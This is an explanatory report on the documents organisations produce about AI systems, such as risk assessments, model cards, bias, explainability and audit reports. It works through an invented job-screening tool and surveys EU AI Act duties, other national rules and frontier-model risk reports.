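# AI risk assessments, model documentation and audit reports: what each contains and who produces it

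## What the five documents are and who is involved

AI risk assessments, model documentation, bias assessment reports, explainability reports and audit reports are written records that organisations produce about the AI systems they build or use. They help managers decide whether to approve a system, customers decide whether to buy it and regulators judge it in any later investigation. Banks and makers of medical devices kept comparable files long before machine learning became common.

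Outsiders need the documents because they can learn little from the AI system itself. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that introduces the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. That makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone. Most regulatory audits of AI systems therefore rely on documentation as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper on software that checks such documentation against several laws at once. The paper also describes the documentation as fragmented. Different people record different stages of a system's life, and the usual templates focus more on technical capabilities than on legal obligations. Readers therefore normally need several documents, written by different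 people, to understand a system.

The names of the documents vary too. One company's model documentation is another's "model card" or "technical documentation", and a risk assessment may be called an "impact assessment". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions as the EU first adopted them, has 68 entries, including "risk", "provider" and "conformity assessment" but not "audit", "bias report" or "explainability report". It is safer to identify a document by the question it lets a reader answer than by its title.

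### The screening tool

In an invented example, an employer uses a software vendor's tool to score job applications. Each year the tool scores 10,000 applicants from 0 to 100, and the employer invites everyone who scores 60 or above to an interview. The vendor has finished version 2.1, which is awaiting approval.

The model is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The system is the model together with its interface, its data feeds, the threshold of 60 and the recruiters who act on the result. Raising the threshold to 70 would change who gets an interview without changing the model. If version 2.1 moves 1% of applicants across the threshold, 100 people a year get a different result.

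### The question behind each document

Model documentation describes the model itself. The developers state what they built it for, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what weaknesses they know it has. The best-known format is the model card, a short structured summary that people in the field compare to a nutrition label.

A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong and whether that is acceptable. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An assessor estimates both, then works out the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. To judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, the assessor must compare it with an acceptance criterion, a level that the organisation set in advance.

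A bias assessment report, or bias report, covers how results differ between groups of people, such as women and men or older and younger applicants. An explainability report covers why a model produces the outputs it does and how far people can trust that explanation. Common explanation methods only approximate what a model did, so their explanations can be plausible but wrong.

An audit report gives an independent auditor's signed conclusion on whether stated criteria were met. The criteria might come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. The auditor examines evidence and compares it with the criteria to reach the conclusion.

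The five documents contain four kinds of statement. "The developers trained the model on applications from the past five years" is a description. "The tool invites a smaller share of older applicants" is a measurement. "That difference is acceptable for this job" is a judgement, which measurement cannot produce. "We examined the vendor's calculation and found that it followed the required method" is an independent opinion. Model documentation is mostly description, while bias and explainability reports are mostly measurement. A risk assessment ends in a judgement, and an audit report ends in an independent opinion. Real documents mix these kinds of statement (a model card usually includes measured accuracy, for instance), so the reader has to check which kind each sentence is.

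Suppose the vendor's salesperson tells the employer that "the tool is fair". Nobody can check that claim as stated. How would it appear in each of the five documents?

In the model documentation, a claim that the tool is fair would have to be stated as a fact about how the vendor built or tested it. The developers might write that the model does not receive an applicant's sex or age. Even if this is true, the employer may learn little from it about fairness, because other details, such as the year of a degree or a long break from work, can indicate sex or age indirectly.

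The analyst who writes the bias report would replace "fair" with something that can be counted, such as the share of each group that scores 60 or above. If the shares are close, the tool is even-handed in that sense, but it could invite equal shares of two groups and still make more mistakes about the members of one. The analyst has to state which comparison the figures support.

For the explainability report, someone would examine which factors affect the scores. They might find that a gap in employment lowers them. The employer can then debate whether that is a legitimate reason to reject an applicant, a question it would not have known to raise from the group figures alone. The writer would also have to show that the gap really lowers the score and that the finding is not an artefact of the explanation method.

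A risk assessment covers how likely the hiring tool is to wrongly reject people from some group, how badly that would hurt them, and what the employer does to catch it. The conclusion might be that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion provided that recruiters review a sample of rejected applications. This supports only the claim that the tool is fair enough for this use under these conditions. A named person accepts the residual risk and is answerable for that decision.

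An auditor could report that the vendor calculated the group figures by a specified method, on specified data, and that they fell within a specified limit, but would not give an opinion on fairness in general. This claim is much narrower than the salesperson's, but it is the only one of the five from someone with no stake in selling or using the tool. Its value is also limited by the audit criteria. If they cover only sex and ethnicity, a clean audit report is no evidence about disability.

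### The parties

The AI Act mainly distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The vendor of the screening tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that commissioned such a tool and put it into service under its own name would be both, with both sets of duties.

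The provider's developers build and train the model. They know the most about it, and they also most want it approved. A validator tests and criticises the model, and needs enough independence from the developers to say that it does not work. Many validators work for the same company. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. In the AI Act, "validation data" means data for evaluating a model and tuning it during development.) An auditor is also independent but works from criteria that someone has already set, whereas a validator may well object that the tool is predicting the wrong thing.

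An approver has the authority to permit, restrict or refuse the release or use of a system. The screening tool has at least two approvers. A manager at the vendor decides whether to release version 2.1, and a manager at the employer decides whether to use it on real applicants. The employer's manager knows the job and the applicants better than the vendor's manager does, but knows the model almost entirely from what the vendor has written.

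Large AI companies divide the work more finely. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies one part of the EU's code for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the code, providers must allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In this report's terms, the approver and the developer team roughly correspond to oversight and ownership, and validators and internal auditors to the other two.

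Under the AI Act, each EU country has a regulator called a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market. For some products, a separate organisation called a "notified body" assesses the system before it goes on the market. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can also go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documentation held under the Act when they need it for their work.

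That last route matters to the affected person, here the job applicant. Applicants bear the consequences of a bad score but seldom see any of the five documents. The table lists who usually sees them.

| Document | Usual writer | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | The provider's developer team | Validator, deployer, auditor, regulator |
| Risk assessment | The provider for the product; the deployer for its own use of it | Approvers at both organisations, auditor, regulator |
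| Bias assessment report | Analysts at the provider or deployer, or an outside specialist | Approver, regulator, sometimes the public |
| Explainability report | The developer team or a validator | Approver, deployer's staff who answer applicants' complaints |
| Audit report | An independent auditor | Approver, customers, regulator, sometimes the public |

### Where the duties come from

An organisation may write these documents because a law requires them, a supervisor expects them, it has adopted a standard that calls for them, or its own policy or a customer's contract requires them. Some of these obligations are much more binding than others.

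The AI Act is the broadest of the laws. Article 2 covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act's heaviest documentation duties fall on high-risk systems, which are either safety parts in regulated products or systems for a list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

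The screening tool fits that description closely. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page on how to classify hiring software, gives the example of a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview. The Commission treats this system as high-risk and sees no exception that would apply. It also treats a ranking tool as high-risk when users may override it, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. It does not treat software that only schedules the interviews as high-risk. These examples are the Commission's interpretation, and its formal guidelines on classification were still a draft in May 2026, according to the IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

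Supervisory guidance is less binding than law, but a supervised company that ignores it faces some consequences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for example, supervises national banks in the United States. Its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) has separate headings for testing; model risk management; documentation and auditability; and internal audit and independent challenge. A bank's staff can tell from those headings what an examiner is likely to ask for.

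The OCC's text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in everyday banking tasks such as credit decisions and fraud detection. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Some agencies still use the old term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, uses the new one on *Super intelligence* (2017), the page that presents its ordinary work on AI testing, guidelines and standards.

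NIST also publishes the most widely known voluntary framework in this area, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, but issues no certificate for following it. *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026) lists the framework's four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Governing means setting policies and assigning responsibility. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding which to treat first and what to do about them. The framework does not prescribe the five documents, but a company that worked through it would have the material for most of them.

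ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, does lead to a certificate. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and routines for handling AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then confirm that the routines exist and that staff follow them. Because the certificate is about the organisation, an employer whose screening tool comes from a certified vendor learns something about how the vendor works, but nothing directly about whether version 2.1 scores people well.

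Company policy accounts for much of the rest, especially at the developers of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of such models in 2025, and that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary even as a few jurisdictions began to turn some practices into law. Ordinary companies often buy software to organize these records. Yang and colleagues compared ten commercial products and found that they typically keep a register of AI systems, listing each system's purpose, owner, data sources and deployment status, and attach risk assessments and test results to each entry. At least five of the ten offered checks against ISO/IEC 42001.

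### The EU AI Act's timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems in the listed uses, which include hiring and credit, were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that date. It dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

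Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one prepared at the Commission's request and published by the EU, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, so the rules will now apply even if the standards are not ready.

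The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If the vendor lawfully sells version 2.1 in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the vendor significantly changes its design on or after that date. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reads the provision as letting a provider keep selling units of the same model until it makes such a change. A private employer could therefore use version 2.1 well into 2028 without the AI Act requiring high-risk documentation for it, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply. The vendor would have to consider with each new release whether the change was significant. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes that systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline. If the vendor had made the tool for city councils, both the vendor and the councils would have to comply by 2 August 2030,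 even without a design change.

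## Risk assessments for a system with a defined use

The vendor of the screening tool writes a risk assessment before it releases version 2.1, and a careful employer writes another before it lets the tool score real applicants. Both know what the tool is for and whose applications it will score, so their task is easier than that of the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose risk reports have to cover uses that nobody can list in advance.

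### What the document contains

A reader first needs to know which version of the system the assessment covers, what job the system does and in what setting. The employer might write "version 2.1, scoring applications for office jobs, threshold of 60, about 10,000 applicants a year". If it later uses the tool to hire warehouse staff, the assessment no longer applies. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its sales material as well as what it writes in the instructions. If the vendor's brochure claimed that the tool "spots future managers", the vendor would have to assess it for that purpose too.

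The assessor then lists the affected people in groups small enough to show who might fare badly. A single group of "applicants" would be too broad. Of the employer's 10,000 applicants, 800 have a gap in their work history, perhaps because they were ill or looked after a child. The average error rate for all applicants could be low even if the tool made many errors on these 800.

The assessor next lists the hazards, which are the ways the system could cause harm. The tool might mark people down for a career gap, misread a foreign qualification or leak personal data. Published lists can remind the assessor of hazards they might otherwise miss. At least 74 classifications of AI risks exist, according to Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, but almost all of them name risks without offering a way to test for them.

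The list should include foreseeable misuse, which the AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Recruiters in a hurry might treat the score as final when the vendor meant it for initial screening. Or the employer might connect the tool to software that sends rejection letters automatically, so no recruiter looks at low-scoring applications.

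For each hazard, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity and names the evidence. A test on last year's applications is stronger evidence than a vendor's assurance, which is stronger than a guess. If the assessor writes only "unlikely", readers cannot tell which kind of evidence supports the estimate. Severity depends on how many people the harm affects, how badly it affects them and whether it can be undone. For example, a recruiter can reverse a wrongful rejection within a week, but not after the employer has filled the job.

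The assessment then describes the safeguards and the residual risk. The assessor has to estimate how well each safeguard works, because "recruiters review rejected applications" could mean they catch nearly every error or hardly any. Someone should write down the acceptance criterion before the test results come in, because an organisation that has already paid for a tool will be tempted to set the limit just above the tool's result.

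The last two items are the named owner of the risk and the triggers for a new review, such as a new model version, a changed threshold, a series of complaints, or a shift in the kind of people who apply.

### The career-gap calculation

Suppose the employer suspects that version 2.1 marks down applicants with career gaps. Experienced recruiters, who cannot see the scores, read a random sample of rejected applications and decide which applicants deserved an interview. The employer estimates from their decisions that the tool wrongly rejects 25% of applicants with gaps and 10% of everyone else.

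The tool would wrongly reject 80 of the 800 applicants with gaps at the 10% rate and 200 at 25%, so 120 more people a year would lose an interview they deserved.

As a safeguard, the employer has recruiters reread rejected applications and reinstate people whom the tool should have passed. Before testing, the employer set a limit of 40 extra wrongful rejections a year, or 5% of the applicants with gaps. Whether the system stays within that limit depends on how many errors the recruiters catch.

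| | Recruiters catch 70% | Recruiters catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with gaps still wrongly rejected | 60 | 80 |
| Number expected at the other applicants' rate | 24 | 32 |
| Extra wrongful rejections | 36 | 48 |
| Limit set beforehand | 40 | 40 |
| Verdict | Within the limit | Over the limit |

The tool is the same in both columns. At a 60% catch rate, the approver should refuse it or send it back for changes, such as retraining by the vendor or assigning more of the employer's recruiters to the review. Raising the limit to 50 would also let the tool pass, but the approver would then be accepting a result that the original limit was meant to rule out.

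The recruiters must catch at least two thirds of the errors to reduce them from 120 to 40, and a 70% catch rate is only slightly above that. If the employer measured the 70% in a trial with 100 known errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so the true rate could be too low. The trial would need roughly 730 known errors for the whole interval to be above two thirds. The assessment should give the size of the trial alongside the percentage.

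The catch rate also depends on how many rejected applications the recruiters reread. If they recognise nine out of ten errors they see, they have to reread 78% of rejected applications to catch 70% of the errors. A spot check of one in ten applications would catch 9% of them.

A less visible assumption is that recruiters catch the same share of errors in both groups. Recruiters may, like the tool, count career gaps against applicants. If they catch 70% of the errors about other applicants but only 60% of those about applicants with gaps, 80 people with gaps remain wrongly rejected, compared with an expected 24. That excess of 56 is well over the limit, even though the overall catch rate is still about 68%.

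At a 70% catch rate, the excess passes 40 once about 890 applicants a year have gaps, so a modest rise in their number would break the limit even if the tool stayed the same. The employer could use that number as a trigger for review. The calculation does not show whether the tool is lawful. If most people with gaps are women, discrimination law may apply regardless of the limit the employer chose, and the analyst would compare the selection rates of women and men in a bias assessment report.

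### Risk matrices

Most hazards on the list will not have figures like these, so assessors often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In the common five-by-five version, they rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a "likely" (4) harm of "moderate" (3) severity scores 12 out of 25. The grid shows low scores in green, middle scores in amber and high scores in red.

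Ratings such as "minor" and "major" mean little unless someone defines them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defines them for government users of AI. For harm to privacy, "minor" covers an isolated exposure of limited sensitive data that affects a small group, and "major" covers serious misuse that affects a large segment of the population. Two officials using these definitions could still disagree about a rating, but they would be applying the same standard.

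Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating. Suppose each likelihood band is 20 percentage points wide and each severity band covers 20 people. A 41% chance of harming 41 people falls in the third band on both scales and scores 9. A 39% chance of harming 79 people falls in the second likelihood band and the fourth severity band, so it scores 8. The expected number of people harmed is about 17 in the first case and 31 in the second. An employer that dealt with risks in order of score, highest first, would treat the smaller risk first.

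Cox found a worse problem where likely harms tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. In one of his examples, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a single dividing line at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, with an expected harm of 0.14, while a risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 is rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.09. Every medium risk in the example is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better to choose between them at random. Likelihood and severity are plausibly related in this way for AI systems, where small errors are common and grave ones rare.

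One reply is that Cox's standard, likelihood multiplied by severity, is not the only reasonable one. An organisation may want to treat a rare catastrophe as worse than many small harms with the same expected total. This supports some high ratings for rare events, but not the reversal between 41 and 79 people, which comes only from where the bands begin and end.

A rough ranking is still useful for triage. Cox worked out rules for colouring a matrix so that every risk in the red cells is larger than every risk in the green ones. An employer with 40 hazards and two analysts can use such a matrix to decide what to measure first, but should not use it to approve the tool. If "moderate" covers anything from 10 to 100 people, 36 extra wrongful rejections and 48 fall in the same cell, although 36 is within the employer's limit and 48 is over it.

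When test data exist, risk assessors can use them instead of guessing, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues did at Eticas, their AI auditing company. They took published results on whether GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, would reveal an email address that someone had entered earlier in the same session. It never did when testers only asked for the address. After they showed it one example of a model giving an address away, it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. The auditors used fixed bands to convert these rates into severity scores of 1, 4 and 5, and reported the worst score. An average rate of about 45% would have hidden how much a few examples increased the risk.

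The bands still depend on judgement. For data that a model memorised in training, the auditors start the top severity at a rate of 30% instead of 60%, reasoning that the person concerned does not know about the exposure. They describe the bands as a first calibration. They publish the bands in full only for this example and withhold most of the others, so outsiders can check the method but not most of its grades.

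Some assessors reject numerical ratings for harm to rights. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises scientists who apply for EU research money. His method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*) and does not combine the ratings into one score. A good result on privacy therefore cannot cancel out a bad one on equal treatment, and the approver has to weigh them openly.

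### What Article 9 requires of providers

The vendor's duty in the EU comes from Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented "risk management system". Despite the name, this is a process that continues for as long as the product is in use. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out four steps. The provider must:

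1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate further risks that show up in data collected after the system goes on sale;
4. adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. For any remaining risk, it must then add controls where appropriate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the career-gap problem, the vendor would have to consider retraining the model before writing "recruiters should review rejected applications" in the manual. It would also have to consider what skills and training recruiters are likely to have.

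Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has already set. It must also judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. The Act does not set an acceptable level. One provider could set its limit at 40 extra wrongful rejections and another at 400, and both could complete every step. A regulator who objected to the higher limit would have to argue that it was unreasonable for this use.

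Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If an employer assigns too few recruiters to the review, the vendor can warn against this but cannot prevent it.

The vendor describes its risk assessment in the technical documentation, which regulators can request but don't receive automatically. For hiring systems, the vendor checks its own compliance, so no outside body has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale. The employer has a right to the instructions for use, which must describe known risks, but it needs a contract clause to get the assessment itself.

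### Which deployers owe an Article 27 assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to three kinds of deployer:

- bodies governed by public law, for systems in nearly all the listed sensitive uses (the exception is critical infrastructure);
- private organisations that provide public services, for the same systems;
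- any deployer of a system that evaluates people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance.

Hiring is on the list of sensitive uses, but it is not one of the uses for which every deployer must carry out an Article 27 assessment. An ordinary private employer therefore does not have to carry one out for the screening tool, although the tool is high-risk. A city council that uses the same tool must carry one out because it is a public body. The 2026 amendments did not change these rules.

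Private organisations that provide public services are harder to identify. As A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* notes, the Act's recitals link such services to tasks in the public interest. Their examples include healthcare, education and housing. A private hospital that scores applications for nursing jobs seems to be covered, because Article 27 depends on what the organisation does, even if the AI system is not part of the public service. The article does not cover a supermarket that scores applications for cashier jobs. The Commission has drafted an explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment, and a hospital would be wise to read the final version.

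The council's assessment has six parts. It must describe:

- the process in which it will use the tool;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

Article 27's list does not include an acceptance criterion or a judgement that the residual risk is tolerable. A council could complete all six parts and report that the tool wrongly rejects 48 extra people a year without stating whether that is too many. It would do better to include that judgement. The council must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require it to wait for approval.

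The duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules for the listed uses. The official form is still a draft. The public can comment on it until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version, according to the European Commission's announcement of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Councils that want to start earlier can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote mainly for public bodies.

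The 2026 amendments changed how the fundamental rights assessment fits with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The old wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the fundamental rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one where they overlapped. The council may now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in.

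The private employer will still normally need a data protection assessment to score 10,000 applicants, and the AI Act requires it to use the vendor's information when writing one. The employer must also assign competent people to oversee the tool, tell applicants about it, and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the regulator. This would be hard to do without some record of which risks it was looking for.

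### Rules and guidance outside the EU

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, explains how to assess the effects of an AI system on individuals and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part and what to record, including intended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it does not lead to a certificate. Article 27 does not require the employer to do an assessment, but the employer could use this standard to structure a voluntary one.

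Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and was revised in 2025, requires federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the planned system, and publish the result. The answers to the risk questions produce a percentage score, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

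A second group of questions covers safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for them, the method takes 15% off the risk score. Below 80%, there is no reduction. With the reduction, a system with a raw score of 54% would drop from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. The scoring makes departments easy to compare, but it measures how many safeguards a department reports, not how well they work. A department whose recruiters catch 60% of errors could earn the same points as one whose recruiters catch 70%.

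The US federal rules put more emphasis on independent review and sign-off. The Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, is the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its memo M-25-21 of April 2025 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must complete an impact assessment before it uses such a system. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model, the possible effects on people, the schedule for reassessment and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign.

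An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small pilot programs are exempt under certain conditions. Otherwise, agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

The memo presumes that AI used as a principal basis for hiring decisions, including the screening of applicants, is high-impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has since advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), which dates the advice to August 2026. Whether the screening tool is high-impact would depend on how an agency used it. If an agency rejected everyone who scored below 60 without further review,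 it would be hard to deny that the score was a principal basis for the rejection. An agency whose staff read every application would have a better case that the tool was not high-impact. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a ranking tool as high-risk even when recruiters can override it.

Since January 2026, California's privacy agency has required a risk assessment from businesses that are covered by the state's consumer privacy law and handle personal information in certain risky ways. These include using automated technology for significant decisions, according to Mondaq's *The CPPA Finalizes Rules on ADMT, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*. Hiring counts as such a decision, and the law protects job applicants as well as customers. A large private employer that used only the threshold of 60 to decide who gets an interview would therefore need an assessment in California,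 though not under Article 27 in the EU.

A business that sells such technology must give its customers all the information they need for the assessment, according to Goodwin's *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). Goodwin also reports that the agency softened the rules. An earlier draft prohibited any processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits. In the final version, restricting or prohibiting such processing is the goal of the assessment, which leaves more of the decision to the business.

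The employer must assess a new use before starting it, but has until the end of 2027 to assess a use that began before 2026. The assessment must record who reviewed or approved it. The employer must update it at least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. For assessments from 2026 and 2027, businesses file only summary information and a signed confirmation with the agency by 1 April 2028. They must submit the full report within 30 days if the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it, according to Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*.

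In Colorado, by contrast, a 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments from many companies that use AI for important decisions, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to take effect. The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Companies must instead notify people and give them an explanation after an unfavourable decision. The law also provides for record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, and it covers job applicants. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed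 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Rule or guidance | Who writes the assessment | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Stays in the provider's files; regulators on request | Applies to hiring tools from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Market surveillance authority receives the results | Applies from December 2027; template in draft |
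| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Whoever the organisation decides | Voluntary guidance, published in 2025 |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | The public | Mandatory; directive revised in 2025 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | The official who accepts the risk; OMB can ask for evidence of compliance | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
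| California privacy rules | Businesses with risky uses of personal information | Privacy agency gets a summary; full report on request | In force; first filings due April 2028 |
| Colorado's AI law | Nobody | Nobody | Impact assessment repealed; notice duties start January 2027 |

### The quality of completed assessments

There is more evidence on whether organisations complete their assessments than on whether the assessments are right. After the US deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read their published lists of AI uses for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its active high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its list showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several large departments, including Justice and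 Homeland Security, had not published an updated list.

The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, so the category's requirements no longer applied to them. These changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But anyone who judges such a regime by its completed assessments should also check which systems left the category shortly before the deadline.

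An assessor can fill in every field of a form and still miss important risks. Data protection assessments, for example, should in principle cover all the rights that a use of personal data might endanger, but Mantelero concludes from an analysis of practice that they cover rights other than data protection only to a limited extent. Assessors also tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about the other rights. For the screening tool, such an assessment might deal thoroughly with how long the employer stores applications and barely mention the 120 people with career gaps. A council that copies one into its Article 27 assessment, as the 2026 amendments allow, would have to add its own analysis of discrimination.

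## Risk reports on the most advanced general-purpose models

A company that releases a general-purpose model cannot calculate a figure like the employer's 120 extra wrongful rejections a year, because people may use the same model to draft a lawyer's letter, debug a hospital's software and answer a student's chemistry questions.

Risk assessors at these companies therefore start from a capability and a route to severe harm. For biological weapons, the capability might be giving correct laboratory advice to someone without training. To cause harm, that person would have to ask the model for help with a dangerous pathogen, get past the filters that should block the request, obtain the materials and carry out the work. The assessor looks for evidence that at least one of these steps would fail. Nobody has a record of past disasters to estimate the odds from, so the company has to argue from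 test results and other indirect evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These reports have little to do with everyday harms. If the vendor had built the screening tool on a general-purpose model, the model developer's risk report would not help the employer with the 800 applicants who have career gaps.

### The Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, commits them to writing a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Seven "measures" govern the report's contents and timing.

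| Measure | What the provider must supply or do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Model description | Describe how it built the model, what the model can do, how people use it and how the provider intends it to behave |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Justify why the risk is acceptable, and state when that justification would no longer hold |
| 7.3 Risk analysis | Give risk estimates, test results, safeguards and their limits, and development plans for the next six months |
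| 7.4 External reports | Attach available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Report developments that affect risk management generally, such as model reasoning that people find harder to read |
| 7.6 Updates | Revise the report when its justification weakens, and at regular intervals for the most capable models |
| 7.7 Delivery | Give the AI Office access by the time the model goes on the market |

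The justification in Measure 7.2 makes the Model Report a risk document, since the code has a separate Model Documentation Form for describing a model. To write this justification, the provider must normally have defined risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider then judges whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin.

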